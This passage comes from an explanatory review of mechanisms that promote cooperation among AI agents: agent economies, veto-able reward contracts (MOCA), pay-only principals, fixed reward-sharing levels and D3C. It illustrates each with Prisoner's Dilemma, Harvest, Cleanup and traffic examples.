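Money also has limits that simulated rewards lack. The payer has to raise it, and the owner can turn it down. Fines are even harder to impose, because a planner can't take an owner's money unless the owner has agreed to pay or is legally required to.

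### Who could hold authority over other people's agents?

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers a future in which AI agents trade with one another too quickly for people to supervise each decision. Different users and organizations would control the agents, so perhaps no single party would see the whole system's state. That would rule out a planner like LOPT's, which observes everything.

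Tomašev and colleagues argue that any authority would have to set most of its rules in advance, because people often couldn't intervene in time. They point to the 2010 "flash crash," in which automated trading is thought to have triggered a sudden market collapse.

One of the main concerns Tomašev and colleagues raise is permeability, the degree to which the agent economy and the human economy can affect each other. A designer could reduce it by separating the two, so that a crash among agents would do less damage to the human economy. But permeability results from many people's choices and no single actor controls it, so they conclude that changing it would require solving a collective action problem. Setting up a planner for everyone's agents would raise the same difficulty, because each owner might want the planner to control the other agents but not its own.

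A special currency for agents is one possible answer to the reviewer's question. In one of Tomašev and colleagues' examples, two personal assistants try to book the same accommodation for their users. One gives way and receives payment in the currency, which it can spend later on a request that matters more to its user. This peer incentive doesn't require access to any agent's training. But some central power would remain, because someone would have to issue the currency and regulate its exchange for ordinary money.

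A marketplace that hosts other people's agents could hold similar power over the agents that trade there. The platform in Brero and colleagues' experiments, for example, could hide sellers that charged too much. The agents' owners would accept such rules by joining, but that consent means little if they have nowhere else to trade.

### Contracts that any agent can veto

Christoffersen and colleagues divide the power over rewards between the agent that proposes a change and the agents that must approve it. Their formal contracts work as follows:

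1. One agent, fixed in advance, proposes a contract. It specifies how much reward will move between agents for each state and combination of actions, and it can include a payment on signing. All transfers sum to zero.
2. The other agents accept or decline. A single refusal cancels the contract, and everyone plays the original game.
3. If all accept, the agents play with the new rewards. They can still take any action.
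4. The environment makes the transfers automatically, which is the job an outside enforcer would do in practice.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a contract could require any defector to transfer 1.5 in reward to the other agent. Cooperating is then the better choice whatever the other agent does, as it was when a revenue-neutral planner imposed the same transfer. Each agent expects 3 if both accept and 1 if either declines, so both have a reason to accept.

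A contract differs from a gift because the agents commit to the payments before they act. If an agent can only give reward after the other has acted, it has no reason to give any in a one-shot game. A contract also differs from a promise to take a particular action. A selfish agent would not promise to clean a river for nothing, but it might accept a contract that pays it for each piece of waste it removes.

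#### Why the proposer wants the best outcome

The main theorem applies to games where every agent sees the full state. If one agent makes all the proposals and the set of possible contracts is rich enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximizes welfare. In such an equilibrium, no agent could gain by changing its policy at any point in the game, which rules out threats that an agent wouldn't carry out.

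The proposer can keep everything except what the others would get by refusing, so it does best when the total is as large as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the largest total is 6 and the partner would get 1 by refusing, which leaves 5 for the proposer. To get that 5, the proposer could add to the contract above a signing payment of 2 from its partner. Both agents would cooperate and earn 3 each, and the payment would leave the proposer with 5 and its partner with 1.

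Such contracts work even when a lone defector earns 5 instead of 4, the version of the game in which Jackson and Wilkie's simultaneous promises failed. A single proposer would still choose mutual cooperation because it gives the highest total payoff.

The drawback of a single proposer is that it takes the whole gain. Christoffersen and colleagues show that letting several agents propose, which might seem fairer, can leave welfare below the maximum. An agent can use its own contract to steer the game toward a state where it would do better by refusing the next proposal, so the next proposer must offer it more.

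#### How learning agents used contracts

Christoffersen and colleagues tested contracts in five games with two, four and eight agents, and ran each test five times. They designed a type of contract for each game and let the agents settle one number in it. In Cleanup, the number was a payment of up to 0.2 for each piece of waste an agent removed, with the other agents paying equal shares. In Harvest, it was a charge of up to 10 for picking an apple where few other apples grew nearby. In a driving game, an ambulance paid cars that stayed behind it at a merge and charged cars that stayed ahead.

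Standard learning was enough in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it often failed in Harvest and Cleanup. Early in training, the agents didn't know how to play under a given contract, so they couldn't judge its value. The paper's training method, MOCA, therefore separates the two tasks. For the first 90% of training, agents learn to play under randomly chosen contracts. They then stop changing how they play and learn which contracts to propose and accept.

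In the three more complex games, agents trained with MOCA reached higher welfare than selfish learners or agents that could give gifts, and did at least as well as a single controller trained to run all the agents. The exceptions were the two-agent versions of Harvest and Cleanup, where agents had enough space to stay out of each other's way and the dilemma was weak. The single controller is a less demanding benchmark than it sounds because it has to choose among every combination of the agents' actions, which makes learning hard. Agents with contracts sometimes outperformed it.

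These results support contracts as a way to change behavior more than they support the veto. To help agents explore, the researchers counted the votes of only two randomly chosen non-proposing agents during the second stage of training. With eight agents, five of the other seven had no say at any one time. Requiring everyone's approval would have made acceptance much rarer. If each agent independently accepts a contract 80% of the time, two agents both accept 64% of the time, but all seven accept only 21% of the time.

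### Enforcement and consent

The agents in these experiments could not break a contract, because the environment changed their rewards directly. In practice, an enforcer would have to check what each agent did and transfer the reward. It would need much of a planner's power over rewards, but it wouldn't choose the incentives or define welfare.

Using money would reduce the power the enforcer needs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each owner could deposit 1.5 before play, and the enforcer could pay out the deposits without access to the agents' training. The enforcer would still have to know who defected. Christoffersen and colleagues show that it can rely on the state of the world alone if each agent's deviation would leave distinct evidence. A dirty river often wouldn't provide that evidence, since several agents could have failed to clean it.

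A contract can also protect an agent from the kind of exploitation that Chelărescu found. An agent contracted to pull a lever for a fixed payment won't go unpaid while the contract lasts. Chelărescu's agents, by contrast, could reject a payment when it arrived but couldn't secure a future one.

But consent protects an agent only to the extent that the agent would do well without a contract. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the partner accepts a payoff of 1 because that is what it would get without a contract. If the proposer could reduce that payoff to 0, it could take all 6, because the partner would have no better option. A proposer therefore has a reason to reduce what its partner would get by refusing.

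Differences in ability between AI assistants would make the problem worse. Tomašev and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users. They expect assistants to negotiate far more often than people do, so a small advantage in each deal could add up to a large one. A less capable assistant might also agree to terms that its user would have refused.

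### A principal that can pay but not fine

Ivanov and colleagues argue that methods that change rewards during training assume an "unrealistic freedom of intervention." In their contracts, the principal can only offer payments for results, so an agent that ignores the offer loses nothing it already had. Payments to other agents could still change how those agents treat it.

In the basic model, the principal doesn't have to see what the agent does. In one of Ivanov and colleagues' examples, working costs the agent 0.8 and succeeds 90% of the time, while shirking costs nothing and succeeds 10% of the time. If the principal pays 1 for success in a single round, the agent expects 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 from working and 0.1 from shirking, so any payment above 1 makes working the better choice.

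Their version for several agents lacks this advantage, because the principal sees everyone's actions. In the Coin Game, where each of two agents should leave the other's coins alone, the payments came to just over 30% of welfare. The trained principal was then tested with new agents whose workings it couldn't see. These agents followed its recommendations in about 80% to 90% of situations, and welfare stayed close to the best level.

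Contracts become much larger as the group grows because each agent's payment can depend on what everyone does. If each agent has four possible actions, each agent's contract lists 16 payments per state in a group of two and more than a million in a group of ten. To avoid this, Ivanov and colleagues' principal recommends an action to each agent and works out the payments after the agents act. The agents don't see the full terms in advance, so outside a simulation they would have to trust the principal.

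It is also unclear who would fund such a principal. Ivanov and colleagues cite a navigation app that benefits when drivers explore new routes, but that company would pay for its own gain rather than for everyone's. In the Coin Game, the designers made the principal value welfare ten times as much as payment, so it would spend up to 10 to raise the agents' total reward by 1, which few real organizations would do.

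### Committing to share rewards

A simpler agreement is for each agent to keep a fixed proportion of its reward and divide the rest equally among the others. The self-interest level, as Willis and colleagues call it, is the largest proportion agents can keep while still preferring to cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it is 75%. An agent that keeps a proportion *s* gets 3 from mutual cooperation and 4*s* from defecting against a cooperator, so it prefers to cooperate when *s* is below 0.75. If the other agent defects, cooperating gives 4 × (1 − *s*) and defecting gives 1, so the limit is the same.

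This agreement needs only one number, however many agents and actions there are. But agents may have to give away a larger share of their rewards as the group grows. In the earlier game, each agent can put 1 into a pool that is tripled and split equally. Contributing becomes worthwhile only if each agent keeps less than 60% of its reward in a group of five, or less than 10% in a group of 30.

#### How much sharing do larger games need?

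Willis and colleagues estimated the self-interest level in seven-agent versions of Harvest and Cleanup. They first trained selfish agents, then gradually increased the proportion of their rewards that the agents shared until the agents did about as well as the best-performing groups. They ran each experiment five times.

The most that agents could keep of their own rewards and still cooperate was an estimated 29% to 33% in Harvest and 25% to 29% in Cleanup. In Harvest, the total reward averaged 540 when agents kept 29% and 295 when they kept 33%. These limits are about twice the 14% that each agent would keep if all rewards were shared equally, but agents still had to give away roughly 70%.

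These thresholds are approximate. In Cleanup, agents that kept 29% did worse than those that kept 25%, with a *p*-value of 0.06. Willis and colleagues used a cutoff of 0.1, but under the more common cutoff of 0.05, the Cleanup estimate would match the one for Harvest. The threshold also depends on what the agents have already learned. Agents that had practiced alone, and so had no experience competing with others, learned to cooperate while keeping slightly more.

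Sharing slightly lowered the agents' performance in a third game, Externality Mushrooms, where agents choose between mushrooms that reward only the eater and mushrooms that reward others too. Total reward was highest when one agent used the supposedly selfish policy, although the game looks like a social dilemma.

#### Would agents agree to share?

The experimenters imposed these proportions, so the results don't show that selfish owners would agree to them. In the five-agent pool game, suppose all five agree to keep half their rewards and share the rest. They all contribute, and each ends with 3. If one stays out and the other four share among themselves, those four still contribute. Each agent then receives 2.4 from the pool, but the outsider also keeps its 1, for a total of 3.4. Each agent would therefore prefer to stay out while the others commit.

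If the agreement took effect only when everyone joined, this temptation would disappear. An agent that refused would end with 1 instead of 3, because nobody would contribute. But any one agent could then block the agreement or demand a larger share in return for joining.

#### Letting agents learn how much to share

Gemp and colleagues object that a central coordinator has to collect every agent's preferences, collect them again when they change, and account for a rapidly growing number of interactions, and that the whole system fails if the coordinator does. Their method, D3C, lets each agent adjust how it splits its own reward or loss. In most experiments, each agent starts by keeping 99%. It then tries a small random change to the split for a while and, if its results get worse, shifts the split in the opposite direction.

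In one test, four drivers choose between two routes, each with a slow road and a road that becomes congested. When the drivers split evenly, each trip takes 65 minutes. A new shortcut connects the two congested roads, and each driver saves time by taking it whatever the others do. But when all four take it, each trip takes 80 minutes. Selfish learners ended up with 80-minute trips, while drivers using D3C came close to the best average time.

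In five-agent Cleanup, agents using D3C earned more reward, both individually and as a group, than agents that learned selfishly. When agents trained on the group's total reward, two always cleaned while three collected the apples. Agents using D3C took turns, and all five ended with a positive return.

D3C guarantees a balanced budget, but not efficiency, voluntary participation or equilibrium behavior. Gemp and colleagues cite the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, which they summarize as showing that no mechanism can guarantee all four. They encourage participation by starting agents with nearly all of their own reward and by showing that agents usually do better with D3C.

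D3C also limits agents' power to refuse, because each agent decides how to divide its own losses but not how much of the others' losses it receives. In one illustration, an agent bears 90% of its own loss, 30% of a second agent's and 50% of a third's. The second and third agents set the 30% and 50% shares. Passing on losses gives others a stake in the harvest when agents share apples, but it also lets a driver in the traffic game pass part of the loss from its delay to another driver without asking.
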